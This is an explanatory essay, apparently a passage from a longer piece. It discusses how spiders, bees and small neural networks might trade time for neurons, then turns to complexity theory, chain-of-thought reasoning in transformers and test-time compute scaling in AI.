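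### Putting some of the work into the silk

The layer in the dome supported the nest and also simplified what the spider had to do next. Hilton Japyassú and Kevin Laland think spiders routinely use silk this way. In *Extended spider cognition*, they argue that a small predator with a varied diet would benefit from handling some information outside its brain, because nervous tissue uses a lot of energy and small animals have larger brains for their body size. A spider that does so could behave in complex ways without more neurons or a long internal computation.

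Japyassú and Laland use mutual manipulability to decide whether an external object is part of an animal's cognitive system. The object qualifies if changing it changes how the animal processes information, and changing the animal's internal state changes the object. Influence in one direction is not enough, because many things affect an animal's thinking without being part of it.

They argue that web threads pass this test. When experimenters tightened the threads leading to one part of a web, the spider responded faster to prey there. Hungry spiders, in turn, tightened the threads themselves and then responded to small fruit flies, which they would often have missed on slack threads. Thread tension filters vibrations before they reach the spider's body. In another experiment, prey arrived only on the horizontal threads, and the spiders learned to pull those harder, leaving a kind of record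 in the web of where food had been coming from.

Web building works in a similar way. The threads a spider has already laid guide where it puts the next one, so it doesn't need to keep a full plan of the web in memory. When experimenters remove part of the temporary spiral that spiders use as scaffolding, the spider often changes which cues it follows. Drugs and brain damage also change the web. But Japyassú and Laland also report that spiders still have to remember distances they have walked and some of their earlier decisions.

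Mutual manipulability seems too generous a test, though. Japyassú and Laland say that it excludes prey, because a change in a spider's attack circuits doesn't immediately alter which prey live nearby. That may be true of prey in general, but not of the spider whose web *Portia* is plucking. *Portia*'s signals change what the resident spider does, and the resident's response changes *Portia*'s next signal. By this test, the resident would be part of *Portia*'s cognitive system during the hunt. The more useful part of their argument is that silk can save a spider some memory and processing, whether or not it counts as part of the spider's mind.

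It is unclear how far this applies to *Portia*, because the experiments on thread tension and web building used web spiders. Japyassú and Laland say only that jumping spiders remain candidates, because they use silk for hunting, finding their way and reproducing.

Cross replies that silk can't explain some of *Portia*'s abilities, which need a brain. One is the use of search images, a temporary readiness to notice one kind of prey. After a single encounter with a kind of spider, *Portia* becomes better at finding hidden spiders of that kind. Cross also cites the expectancy-violation experiments, in which *Portia* responded to a change in the kind or number of prey.

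The reply works well for the shutter experiment. For 90 seconds *Portia* saw no prey, and nothing in view indicated whether the missing spider was brown or yellow. A silk line can mark where a spider has been, and a posture can preserve a direction, but neither could plausibly record colour. *Portia* must have kept that information inside its body, almost certainly in its brain.

This doesn't rule out offloading elsewhere, and a spider could easily do both. In a web, *Portia* might remember which signal worked last, or it might keep no record and just respond to the resident's latest movement. An experimenter could test this by holding the resident still for a minute after a successful signal. If *Portia* started again with the same signal, it would have remembered it, but if it started again at random, it would have been relying on the resident's movements to choose its next signal.

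## Bees that scan and a four-neuron circuit that counts

Researchers have studied the trade of time for neurons more directly in bees than in *Portia*. They have filmed bees inspecting the things they count, and built small simulated networks that also count. A typical bee brain contains fewer than a million neurons.

Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, explain why a small brain might be enough. Large animals have large brains partly because they need larger neurons and partly because they have more copies of the same circuits. The extra copies add precision, detail, storage and parallel processing, but Chittka and Niven doubt that they produce new kinds of behaviour. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka compared many big brains to bigger hard drives. Models suggest that simple versions of counting, attention and sorting things into categories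 need very few neurons.

If this is right, an animal might get by with one copy of a circuit by applying it to each part of a scene in turn.

### Patterns flashed on a screen

An animal that has to inspect a scene bit by bit should do badly when it gets only a glimpse. Nityananda, Skorupski and Chittka (2014) tested this with bumblebees in *Can bees see at a glance?* Each bee flew to a computer screen that showed patterns behind six feeding platforms. The three platforms at the correct patterns held sugar solution, and the other three held bitter quinine. The patterns either stayed on the screen or flashed for 100, 50 or 25 milliseconds. After training, the researchers put plain water on every platform and recorded the bees' choices. Guessing would give 50% correct.

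| What the bees had to tell apart | Always visible | 100 ms | 50 ms | 25 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bar and a blank space | 76% | 72% | 71% | 71% |
| Bars tilted in opposite directions | 73% | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| Blue and yellow circles | 90% | 72% | 67% | 62% |
| Yellow and orange circles | 63% | 65% | 45% | 57% |
| A spider shape and a circle | 63% | 53% | 42% | no result |

The bees could see simple features in flashes too short for scanning. To sweep its gaze along the bar in 25 milliseconds, a bee would have to turn at about 1,500 degrees a second, more than three times the speed observed in bees. The spider shape was much harder to recognise, even though it resembled a crab spider that ambushes bees on flowers and the bees had already experienced simulated attacks from a robotic version. All ten learned to recognise it when it stayed on the screen, but only one did so with flashes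 of 100 milliseconds, and none with flashes of 50. People and monkeys can tell natural scenes from man-made ones in 20 milliseconds or less.

Nityananda and colleagues suspect that bees recognise complex shapes by moving past them. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the shape flashed up every half-second to a second, so a bee that stayed for ten flashes saw it for a full second in total. Separate glimpses evidently didn't work as well as a continuous look.

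The evidence for scanning is indirect, however, because the researchers didn't analyse the bees' flight in detail. A short flash also delivers less light, which might explain the trouble with similar colours. In a control experiment, bees trained on patterns that stayed visible still chose correctly when the patterns flashed for 50 milliseconds. If those bees were telling spiders from circles, a glimpse is enough to recognise a familiar shape but not to learn a new one.

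It is also unclear whether a shortage of neurons makes bees scan. Honeybees take longer to find a coloured target when there are more distracting objects around it, which suggests that they search one object at a time. Nityananda and colleagues cite another experiment in which bumblebees showed no such delay, although their brains are also tiny. A bumblebee's eye cannot resolve details smaller than about one degree, so the bee has to fly close to see detail, and most of the pattern is then out of view. Its eyes may therefore force it to scan, as *Portia*'s narrow retinas do. Chickens have far larger brains than bees, yet they too develop set routes for approaching an object they have to recognise, and *Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* reports that they fail when something disrupts the route.

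### Filming bees as they count

MaBouDi, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, trained 40 bumblebees to choose between patterns of one and three shapes, or two and four, and then filmed their flight. The bees hovered longer in front of patterns with more shapes, as expected if they inspected the shapes one at a time. They returned to a shape they had already inspected less than 1% of the time.

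A bee inspected 32 patterns in two minutes on average, or about one every four seconds including the flight between them. *Portia* usually takes a minute or more over a few prey, so looking at things one by one can't by itself explain the spider's slowness.

The bees didn't scan every shape. They accepted a pattern of four after scanning 2.5 shapes on average, and a pattern of one after scanning 0.5. The researchers counted a shape as scanned only if the bee spent more than a fifth of a second in front of it, so they may have missed some quick looks. A bee that has to tell four from two can also stop at the third shape. But MaBouDi and colleagues accept that bees may take in two shapes at once, which would make the bees' counting partly parallel.

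### How four neurons estimate a number

Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, asked how small a counting circuit could be if the bee's flight delivered the shapes one at a time. Their simulated network has four units:

- The brightness neuron responds when the light changes in the patch in front of the bee, as it does when the bee flies onto a shape or off it.
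- The brightness memory neuron receives a strong signal from the first neuron and feeds its own output back to itself. A single change drives it almost to its maximum.
- The counting memory neuron also feeds back to itself, but the signal it receives is weak, so each change raises its activity only a little.
- The evaluation neuron takes the activity of the brightness memory and subtracts that of the counting memory. The more shapes the bee has passed, the lower the result.

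Suppose a bee has learned to choose displays of two shapes and avoid displays of four, and it then comes to a display of three. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each shape adds 0.08 to the counting memory and none of that memory has faded yet.

| Shapes passed | Brightness memory | Counting memory | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

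In the model, the bee leaves if the evaluation falls below about 0.8 and lands if it finishes its scan first. With these numbers, it would land on a display of two shapes but leave this one at the third shape. Leaving or landing resets both memories. The same circuit can pick the larger number if the bee instead lands when the evaluation falls below the threshold.

Vasas and Chittka first gave the network the views from a real flight. Skorupski and colleagues had filmed a bumblebee that rejected two patterns of four after inspecting three shapes in each, then landed on two patterns of two. The network reproduced these decisions. But one bee's flight is a very small test, and Vasas and Chittka had chosen the connection strengths to show that the network could work.

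The second test used displays of zero to six shapes from a 2018 honeybee experiment by Howard and colleagues, who had concluded that bees understand "less than", "greater than" and zero. Nobody had recorded those flights, so Vasas and Chittka assumed a path that crossed each shape exactly once. The network's output could distinguish numbers up to a limit of between four and six, and was more accurate for numbers that were further apart. The network also ranked a blank sheet below every other number without any concept of zero.

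The model even chose zero over two, which the bees had failed to do. This weakens it as an account of how bees count, because a good model should make the same mistakes as bees. Vasas and Chittka also report that the model follows Weber's law, under which the ease of telling two amounts apart depends on their ratio. Their main comparison, between zero and the other numbers, can't test this because zero has no useful ratio to any other number.

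Both memories fade with time, which limits how slowly a bee can work. Suppose the bee decides only at the end of its scan, and a pause before the third shape halves both memories. The third shape restores the brightness memory to 1.00, but the counting memory has fallen from 0.16 to 0.08 and rises only to 0.16. The evaluation is then 0.84, the same as for two shapes. Vasas and Chittka therefore predict that bees will underestimate a number if something delays them during a scan. Real bees lose this kind of memory in less than ten seconds.

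### What the four neurons leave out

The circuit works only if the bee flies over each shape once. To do that, a bee has to find the shapes, steer between them, remember where it has been and notice when none are left. The four-neuron network does none of this. In the second test, the researchers supplied the path. Vasas and Chittka expect that bees use working memory to avoid going back, but acknowledge that nobody fully understands how.

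Even counting would need more than four real neurons. The brightness neuron adds up signals from many smaller cells that the total leaves out, and Vasas and Chittka estimate that a bee might need tens of memory neurons to cope with noise. The network also registers any change in brightness, whatever the cause. A bee flying across a large ring would cross its dark band twice, so the circuit should treat one ring like two solid discs. Testing bees with rings would be a simple way to check whether they count like this.

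Honeybees can also match numbers, which the model's decision rule does not explain. Skorupski and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees saw a sample of two or three dots and then had to choose the display with the same number. Bees shown three could choose three over two and three over four. A single threshold can favour smaller or larger numbers, but not the one in the middle. These bees must have remembered the sample and compared each display with it, which requires additional circuitry.

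A later model, described in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, uses only one simulated neuron. It learned to fire once for each shape as it received a series of small views, like those of a scanning bee. The researchers compared the neuron's totals themselves to decide which of two displays had more shapes, so the single neuron did only part of the task.

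Comparing these models with one that takes in the whole display at once can exaggerate how many neurons scanning saves. Skorupski and colleagues describe a well-known model of that kind, which used 530 units, rather than four, to estimate numbers up to five. But the larger network had to extract the number from the image without a flight path to separate the shapes. They also mention a network that reproduced key results from people and animals with only 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, so 530 is not a minimum.

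Skorupski and colleagues point out that an extra 500 neurons would be a tiny addition even to a fruit fly's brain, and a bee's brain could easily hold them. Vasas and Chittka have shown that counting by scanning takes very few neurons, but a shortage of neurons for counting is probably not why bees scan. They more likely scan because they need detailed vision, since recognising a complicated shape takes many more neurons than keeping a tally.

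### Recognising a pattern by flying past it

*A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) addresses this harder problem with a larger network based on the bee's visual system. The network receives five overlapping images in a row, like the views of a bee flying sideways past a pattern at 0.1 metres a second. The images reach 5,625 simulated light receptors, whose signals pass through layers of 625, 250 and 50 neurons. A final stage learns which patterns bring a reward.

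Before any training with rewards, the network processed 50,000 samples from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes. Its connections adjusted until the 50 neurons in the last visual layer responded to edges at particular angles, moving in particular directions. Twenty simulated bees then learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, and their success depended heavily on how they viewed the signs.

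| How the simulated bee looked at the pattern | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Scanned the lower left corner at normal speed | at least 98% |
| Scanned the lower half at normal speed | at least 96% |
| Scanned at three times normal speed | 70% |
| Scanned the whole pattern at normal speed | 60–63% |
| Did not move | 60% |
| Viewed the pattern from more than 10 cm away | failed |

Simulated bees that flew past the whole pattern did little better than those that stayed still. They did better when they scanned a small, informative part of it at the right speed, as real bees do. The researchers chose the part and the speed, so the simulated bees did not have to discover them.

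The result for motionless bees is also weaker evidence than it looks. The network's connections had developed from moving images, and the researchers left them unchanged when they stopped the movement. A network of the same size that had developed from still images might have done better. The comparison shows that this network depends on movement, but it doesn't show that small networks in general do.

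MaBouDi and colleagues also reduced the last visual layer to see how few neurons it needed. With 36, the network could still distinguish the two signs, a pair of mirrored spirals and two human faces. With 16, it could distinguish some patterns but not the faces, and with four it responded only to vertical and horizontal edges. These counts exclude the thousands of receptors and hundreds of neurons that feed into that layer, which the network still needed.

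The simulated bee samples the pattern in sequence, but only the eye and the first layer of the network are time-shared, handling one view after another with the same hardware. Each neuron in the last visual layer gets its input from five neurons in the layer before, one for each of the five images. Delays hold back the earlier signals so that all five arrive together. This part of the network therefore uses a separate neuron for each moment and combines the results in parallel.

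The model failed on patterns that differed in how bars were arranged across four quarters, which real bees can learn to distinguish. MaBouDi and colleagues think it would need a longer, more flexible scan and working memory to hold information from one quarter while scanning the next. Its scan always has five steps and it stores nothing afterwards, so it can't use extra time to solve a harder problem, an ability popularly attributed to *Portia*.

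### Small spiders with almost as many neurons

Simulated networks can show that it is possible to trade time for neurons, but not whether animals do it. Very small spiders seem to be good animals in which to study this. *Extended spider cognition* reports that adult orb-weaving spiders vary 400,000-fold in body mass, with no evidence that the smallest perform worse.

The spiderlings that built webs in tiny cylinders don't test whether time can make up for having fewer neurons, however, because they probably had nearly as many neurons as the adults. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues used measurements from a closely related species to estimate that a spiderling has about 123,000 neurons and an adult 137,000, although the spiderling's brain has about 4% of the volume. The spiderling's cell bodies are 4 micrometres across, compared with nearly 11 in the adult, and its brain fills about 48% of the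 front section of its body, compared with 14% in the adult.

The researchers estimated these totals by dividing the volume of the tissue that contains the cell bodies by the volume of an average cell body. This assumes there are no gaps between cells, so both totals are probably too high, but the ratio between them may be about right. The study also didn't measure how fast the spiders worked or how much they explored before building, so we don't know whether the spiderlings took longer than the adults.

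Small spiders may have worse memories than large ones. Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took prey away from the long-legged spider *Pholcus phalangioides* and delayed its search by up to 16 minutes. Small spiderlings then searched for less time, which suggests they forgot the prey sooner, though they may simply have given up more easily. If a small brain does shorten memory, a small spider would have good reason to work quickly, because working slowly would give it more time to forget.

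## What extra time can replace in a computer, and what it cannot

Any computer with enough memory can imitate a bigger one, though more slowly, by reusing the same parts. The imitation usually needs at least as much memory as the bigger computer, so this method helps a small brain only if the brain can store the information it isn't currently using.

### A million units on a hundred thousand

In a network of N simple units, each unit adds up the signals it receives from other units at every step, weighted by the strength of each connection, and sets its own activity from the total. A machine with only n physical units can imitate the network by computing the new activities n at a time, which takes about N/n passes for each step of the network.

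The table's numbers are illustrative. The network has 1,000,000 units with 1,000 inputs each, the machine has 100,000 physical units, and one pass takes 10 milliseconds.

| | Large network | Small machine imitating it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical units | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Passes per step | 1 | 10 |
| Time per step | 10 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Activities to store | 1,000,000 | up to 2,000,000 |
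| Connection strengths to store | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The machine updates units one at a time, and the later updates still depend on the old activities of units that have already changed. It may therefore need to store both the old and the new activities.

The machine takes ten seconds to solve a problem that the network solves in one, a delay that a spider could tolerate if it inspects a scene for minutes. But running more slowly doesn't reduce the storage the machine needs, because it still uses all one billion connection strengths. Its own 100,000 units have only 100 million connections, so it has to keep the other 900 million strengths somewhere else and load a new set for each pass.

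A desktop computer does this easily. At one byte each, the strengths fill a gigabyte of memory, which is separate from the processor and costs little. A brain stores much of its information in the connections between its neurons, so the same tissue both computes and stores. To work like the small machine, it would need a separate store for the strengths it wasn't using and a way to reset its connections ten times per step, and none of the spider experiments shows either.

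To take an extreme case, a *Portia* imitating a human brain would need about 140,000 passes per step by the popular neuron count, or 23 minutes at 10 milliseconds a pass. That is very slow but finite, whereas the spider has nowhere to store the connection strengths of 85 billion neurons.

### One set of connections for the whole scene

The storage problem almost disappears if the large network does the same job in many places. Suppose its million units form ten identical detectors of 100,000 units, each checking a different tenth of the scene for an edge. All ten use the same connection strengths, so the small machine needs only one set of 100 million, which its own connections can hold. It points its single detector at each tenth in turn and stores only the results it needs. To determine whether there is an edge anywhere, it needs to store only one yes-or-no answer.

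This kind of scanning cuts the numbers of units and connections each by a factor of ten. The four-neuron model of a counting bee scans this way, reusing one brightness neuron for every shape.

The saving shrinks when the task involves comparing places with each other. To check whether the left half of a pattern mirrors the right, a machine that reads each place only once has to store the whole left half. If it can reread places, it can check one pair at a time and then erase it. A pattern of ten places then takes ten readings and memory for one place. Comparing every place with every other means checking 45 pairs, which takes up to 90 readings and memory for one place plus a record of which pairs are done.

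Extra looks can therefore replace memory, which reusing the units could not do. *Portia* may save memory this way when it looks back at the lure after finding a gap in a route.

### How far a small memory can go

A memory of S bits has 2^S possible configurations. In a deterministic machine, the present configuration settles the next one. If nothing from outside affects the machine, it must return to an earlier configuration after at most 2^S steps, and from then on it repeats the same loop forever. Any further time is useless. (S has to include every bit that affects the next step, such as the machine's place in its own instructions.)

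This limit matters only when the memory is tiny. With ten bits, the machine repeats within 1,024 steps. With 100 bits and a thousand steps a second, it could run for about 40 billion billion years before repeating. The memory tests on *Portia* required less than seven bits, and a closed machine with seven bits would repeat within 128 steps, or about two minutes at one step a second. The spider very probably has more memory than those tests required, and it isn't a closed machine.

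A machine can partly overcome this limit by using its surroundings as memory. A scene that stays still works as memory it can read but not change. If the machine can also make marks, as a person does when working out long division on paper, each mark with two possible states doubles the number of configurations. A spider could use silk this way. But the machine has to go back to look at a mark, which takes time, and something may have disturbed it.

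### Recomputing instead of remembering

A machine can also save memory by throwing away results and working them out again when it needs them. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that this can save far more than computer scientists had thought possible. If a calculation takes a multitape Turing machine t steps, a machine can do the same calculation with only about √(t log t) units of memory. (A multitape Turing machine keeps its data on several tapes and moves along each tape one square at a time. Log t is roughly the number of times you can halve t before you reach one.)

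In 1975, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant set the previous record of about t/log t units of memory for t steps. For a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, the old method needs about 50,000 units of memory and the new one about 4,500.

The method has four parts:

1. Divide the t steps into blocks of b steps each.
2. Work backwards from the last block. Its result depends on the block just before it and on the blocks that last used the same stretches of tape. Those blocks depend on earlier ones in turn, which gives a branching tree about t/b levels deep.
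3. Recompute a block whenever the calculation needs it, instead of storing its result.
4. Choose b to balance the memory for one block against the memory for keeping track of a position in the tree.

Recomputing alone saves no memory, because the obvious way to work through the tree keeps a partial result of size b at each of its t/b levels, for a total of t. The saving comes from a procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz devised for a different problem. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) explains that earlier researchers had treated data as pebbles that each need their own place. Cook and Mertz found a way to add new data to memory already in use and recover what they need afterwards, so every level of the tree can share much the same space. The total falls to about b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is near √(t log t).

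The simulation takes an enormous amount of extra time. For a block of b steps, one part of the procedure takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with b. If b is 4,500, that number could have more than a thousand digits, so an animal with a few minutes to spare can't use this method. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) notes that the simulation doesn't keep to the original running time, and Quanta Magazine calls practical uses unlikely. Williams left open whether a trade that needs less extra time is possible.

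The theorem also doesn't reduce the main storage requirement in the worked example, which is for the billion connection strengths. In *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, Shalunov (2025) proved a matching result for circuits, which resemble a network of neurons more closely than a Turing machine does. Evaluating a circuit with s gates needs only about √(s log s) units of working memory. But working memory doesn't include the description of the circuit, which the machine can read any number of times. The connection strengths are part of that description, so the theorem could reduce only the storage for the million activities.

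Williams also used the theorem to show that memory is a more powerful resource than time. He told Quanta that this is because memory can be reused and time can't. Some problems that need only s units of memory take nearly s² steps on a multitape Turing machine. If s^1.9 steps were always enough, the theorem would let those steps run in roughly s^0.95 units of memory, so a machine with s units could solve no more problems than the smaller machine. That would contradict an older theorem that more memory always lets a machine solve more problems.

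### Steps that have to wait for each other

A computer with less hardware can do the same work by taking longer, but adding hardware doesn't always make it faster. Boolean circuits give a precise way to describe this. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which combines a few yes-or-no signals. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The depth is how many rounds the computation would take with unlimited hardware.

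A machine that can evaluate p gates at once can finish a circuit with s gates and depth d in at most about s/p + d rounds. The same bound applies to other operations, such as addition. Four units that each add two numbers at a time can sum eight numbers in three rounds, and a hundred units would still need three.

Two classes of problem describe what a machine can do when depth stays fixed:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the input. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. These circuits can't tell whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s.
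- TC0 also allows majority gates, which switch on when more than half of their inputs are on. These gates can count, so they solve the odd-or-even problem.

Some problems seem to need more depth as the input grows. One example is finding the final order of five cups after a long list of shuffles. A machine can combine the shuffles in pairs, then keep pairing the results, so about 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds rather than 1,000. Complexity theorists conjecture that no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length. They write this as TC0 ≠ NC1, where NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n, for an input of length n.

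Other problems appear to resist this kind of shortcut as well. One is evaluating an arbitrary circuit, where nobody knows how to skip ahead without working through the layers. The conjecture NC ≠ P implies that its depth must grow faster than any fixed power of log n. (P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, and NC those that a highly parallel one can solve in a number of rounds that grows as a fixed power of log n.)

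### Why writing out steps helps a language model

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Producing one token therefore takes the same number of sequential steps, however long the text is.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes and reads back before it answers. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, so the whole calculation can become deeper as the chain grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can carry out any circuit with T gates in T chain-of-thought steps. At each step, it looks up the values of two earlier gates in the text, computes the next gate and writes down the result.

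The proof allows a different transformer for each input length and doesn't show that training would find any of them, so Li and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks. On shuffles of five objects, transformers that used a chain solved the task, while those without one mostly scored about 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Some of those without a chain received the same partial results as training targets but couldn't read them back when answering. They did worse than the transformers with a chain, so the benefit didn't come only from extra information during training.

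In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a chain of thought about as long as the input lets a transformer imitate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

A very short chain adds little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of ten yes-or-no tokens can take only 1,024 forms. A wide circuit could check them all at once and keep the consistent one, without working through the steps one by one.

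A chain of thought also provides memory, because each token stays in the text as a partial result. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes the chain as a scratchpad. A spider that looks at a scene for longer gets no such record unless its brain or its surroundings keep one. The comparison between *Portia* and a model that reasons in text is therefore looser than it seems, because the model gains both time and memory.

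Xu and Sato also studied transformers that feed their internal activity back in as input instead of writing tokens. If they are wide enough, these transformers can evaluate a whole layer of a circuit's gates in each round, so the number of rounds they need depends on how many layers the circuit has. A chain of thought evaluates the gates one by one, so its length depends on the total number of gates.

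### Tracing a route or doubling it

One problem in this research, deciding whether a network contains a path from one point to another, resembles the one that *Portia* faces. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can solve it by repeating a few layers about log n times, where n is the number of points. The transformer first finds every pair of points with a direct connection. It then finds every pair joined by a path of up to two connections, by checking whether some midpoint connects to both, then paths of up to four, eight and so on.

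With 128 points, the fast method takes seven rounds, while the slow method, following an unbranched path one connection at a time, could take 127 steps. But the fast method needs a place for every combination of start, midpoint and end, or about 2.1 million places. The slow method only needs to store its current position. A small brain could easily use the slow method but would have no room for the fast one.

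Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found a similar shortcut for a task called k-hop lookup. Each hop goes from a letter in a string back to the previous place where that letter appears, then to the letter just after it. The task is to find the letter reached after k hops from the end of the string. In the string baebcabebdea, one hop from the final "a" leads to "b" and a second leads to "c". A transformer can do this with about log k + 2 layers, instead of k steps in sequence, because it can work out one hop from every position at once and then repeatedly join hops in pairs.

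In training experiments, transformers with four layers could complete about four hops, those with five could complete eight, and those with six could complete 16, the most the researchers tried. A task that looks like a series of dependent steps may therefore have a much faster parallel solution.

Extra width is a poor substitute for depth when no such shortcut fits in the available layers. Merrill and Sabharwal trained six-layer transformers to track a series of shuffles. Doubling the width let them track only about seven more shuffles. At a fixed width, adding about five layers doubled the number they could track. The widths ranged only from 128 to 1,024, so the pattern may not hold for much wider networks.

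### What a model can do without its chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach. It proves that a transformer can't beat this ceiling when filler text or a copy of the question replaces the chain, whatever the transformer's training.

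They also proved that a fixed-depth circuit can't produce a good enough copy of the chain. If a model's accuracy is 40 percentage points above the ceiling, the distribution of copied chains must differ from that of the real ones by at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But once the chain is complete, one more pass is enough to read the answer from it.

Several of the limits in this research depend on conjectures, because it is harder to prove that a machine can't do something than to produce a working design that does it.

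| Limit | Source | Conjecture it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer that stores numbers to a fixed precision can't solve the odd-or-even problem for long inputs without a chain | Li and colleagues | None |
| A chain of about log n steps doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) | None |
| A transformer with fixed layers and no chain can't track long series of shuffles of five objects | Li and colleagues | TC0 ≠ NC1, or none if precision is fixed |
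| Repeating layers about log n times isn't enough to evaluate every circuit | Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) | NC ≠ P |
| The layers needed for k-hop lookup grow with log k, unless the transformer is very wide | Sanford and colleagues | Telling one ring of points from two half-sized rings takes a number of parallel rounds that grows with log n |
| A one-layer transformer needs at least k chain steps for k-hop lookup, unless it is very wide | Sanford and colleagues | None |
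| A transformer can't beat the ceiling without the content of its chain | He and colleagues | None |

The main test by He and colleagues used shuffles of five objects with 60 possible results, and they put the ceiling on accuracy at 1 in 60, the level of guessing. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 were the same, a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could solve the task perfectly. This ceiling therefore depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ, except for transformers with fixed precision.

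The experiments matched the predicted limit. Small transformers with a chain got every answer right for up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Without a chain, two-layer transformers could follow about eight shuffles, four-layer ones about 30, and eight-layer ones about 110.

Erasing a chain doesn't measure how serial a task is, though. The same models fell to the level of guessing on tasks that a fixed-depth circuit could solve perfectly, because they had learned to rely on the chain whether or not the task required one. On a series of four shuffles, Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, got 62% right with its full chain and at most 3% without it. A fixed-depth circuit can handle four shuffles, so the theorem can't explain that failure. The model had presumably not learned to do the task in a single pass.

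Small transformers also failed when their chains had fewer steps than there were shuffles. In theory, a transformer could combine two shuffles in each step and halve the chain's length, so the failure is evidence about what the networks learn in training, not what they could compute.

### Applying the theory to the spider

The theory supports the claim that *Portia* samples a scene in sequence. The spider can use the same narrow retina and the same set of connections for every part of the view, and it can look again because the scene stays in place. Sampling this way mainly takes more time, but the spider still has to remember where it is looking and what it needs from earlier looks.

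Time-sharing in the strict sense is much harder to defend. Watts described a spider that builds up the brain it needs a few percent at a time. If each portion is 4%, the full brain takes 25 passes, so the spider would be 25 times slower than an animal with all the circuits. An inspection that takes the spider two hours would then take the larger brain nearly five minutes, which seems long for choosing between two poles. The spider would also need to store the connections for the other 96%. A home computer such as the ZX80 can switch between jobs because its programs sit in memory, apart from the processor. A spider could similarly apply one circuit to different parts of a scene, but turning the same neurons into different circuits in turn would require a store of connections that nobody has found.

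A spider that considered routes one at a time would need little memory. It would have to remember which route it was considering, which was best so far and how good that one was. With 1,024 routes, it would need ten bits to identify the current route and ten more for the best one. At five seconds a route, the search would take about 85 minutes. The judgements don't depend on one another, so a larger brain could make several at once. A shortage of neurons could therefore lengthen the search, though with two poles it would add only a few seconds.

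If *Portia* instead traces a path from the prey, each section depends on the one before. A larger brain tracing the path the same way would need just as many steps. It could use the doubling method, but on a route with four sections that would save only two steps.

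## Trading model size for reasoning time in AI

Nobody can yet compare spiders that differ only in their number of neurons, but researchers can make similar comparisons with computer programs. Andy Jones did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using Hex, a game where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Each program had a neural network to judge positions and a search procedure to look ahead. Every tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training computation would need about 225 times as much computation during play to match it. Training computation depends on both the size of the network and the length of its training, so this isn't purely a trade between size and time.

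In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found a similar trade in language models. They studied inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. On maths problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, extra inference-time compute let it beat a model about 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra inference-time compute helped little and the larger model did better.

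How much a small model gains from repeated attempts depends on its starting ability. If it solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 1%. Either way, something has to pick the right answer out of the wrong ones.

### Longer chains, more votes and repeated layers

A model can spend extra time in three ways:

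- **A longer chain of thought.** The model writes more intermediate text, which adds both dependent steps and memory.
- **More votes.** The model answers the same question many times and gives the most common answer. No attempt uses the results of another, so a big enough computer could run them all at once.
- **Repeated layers.** The model sends its internal activity through the same layers again before it answers, which adds dependent steps but no written record.

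Voting among many attempts makes a model more reliable only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among thousands of attempts will almost always pick that wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt.

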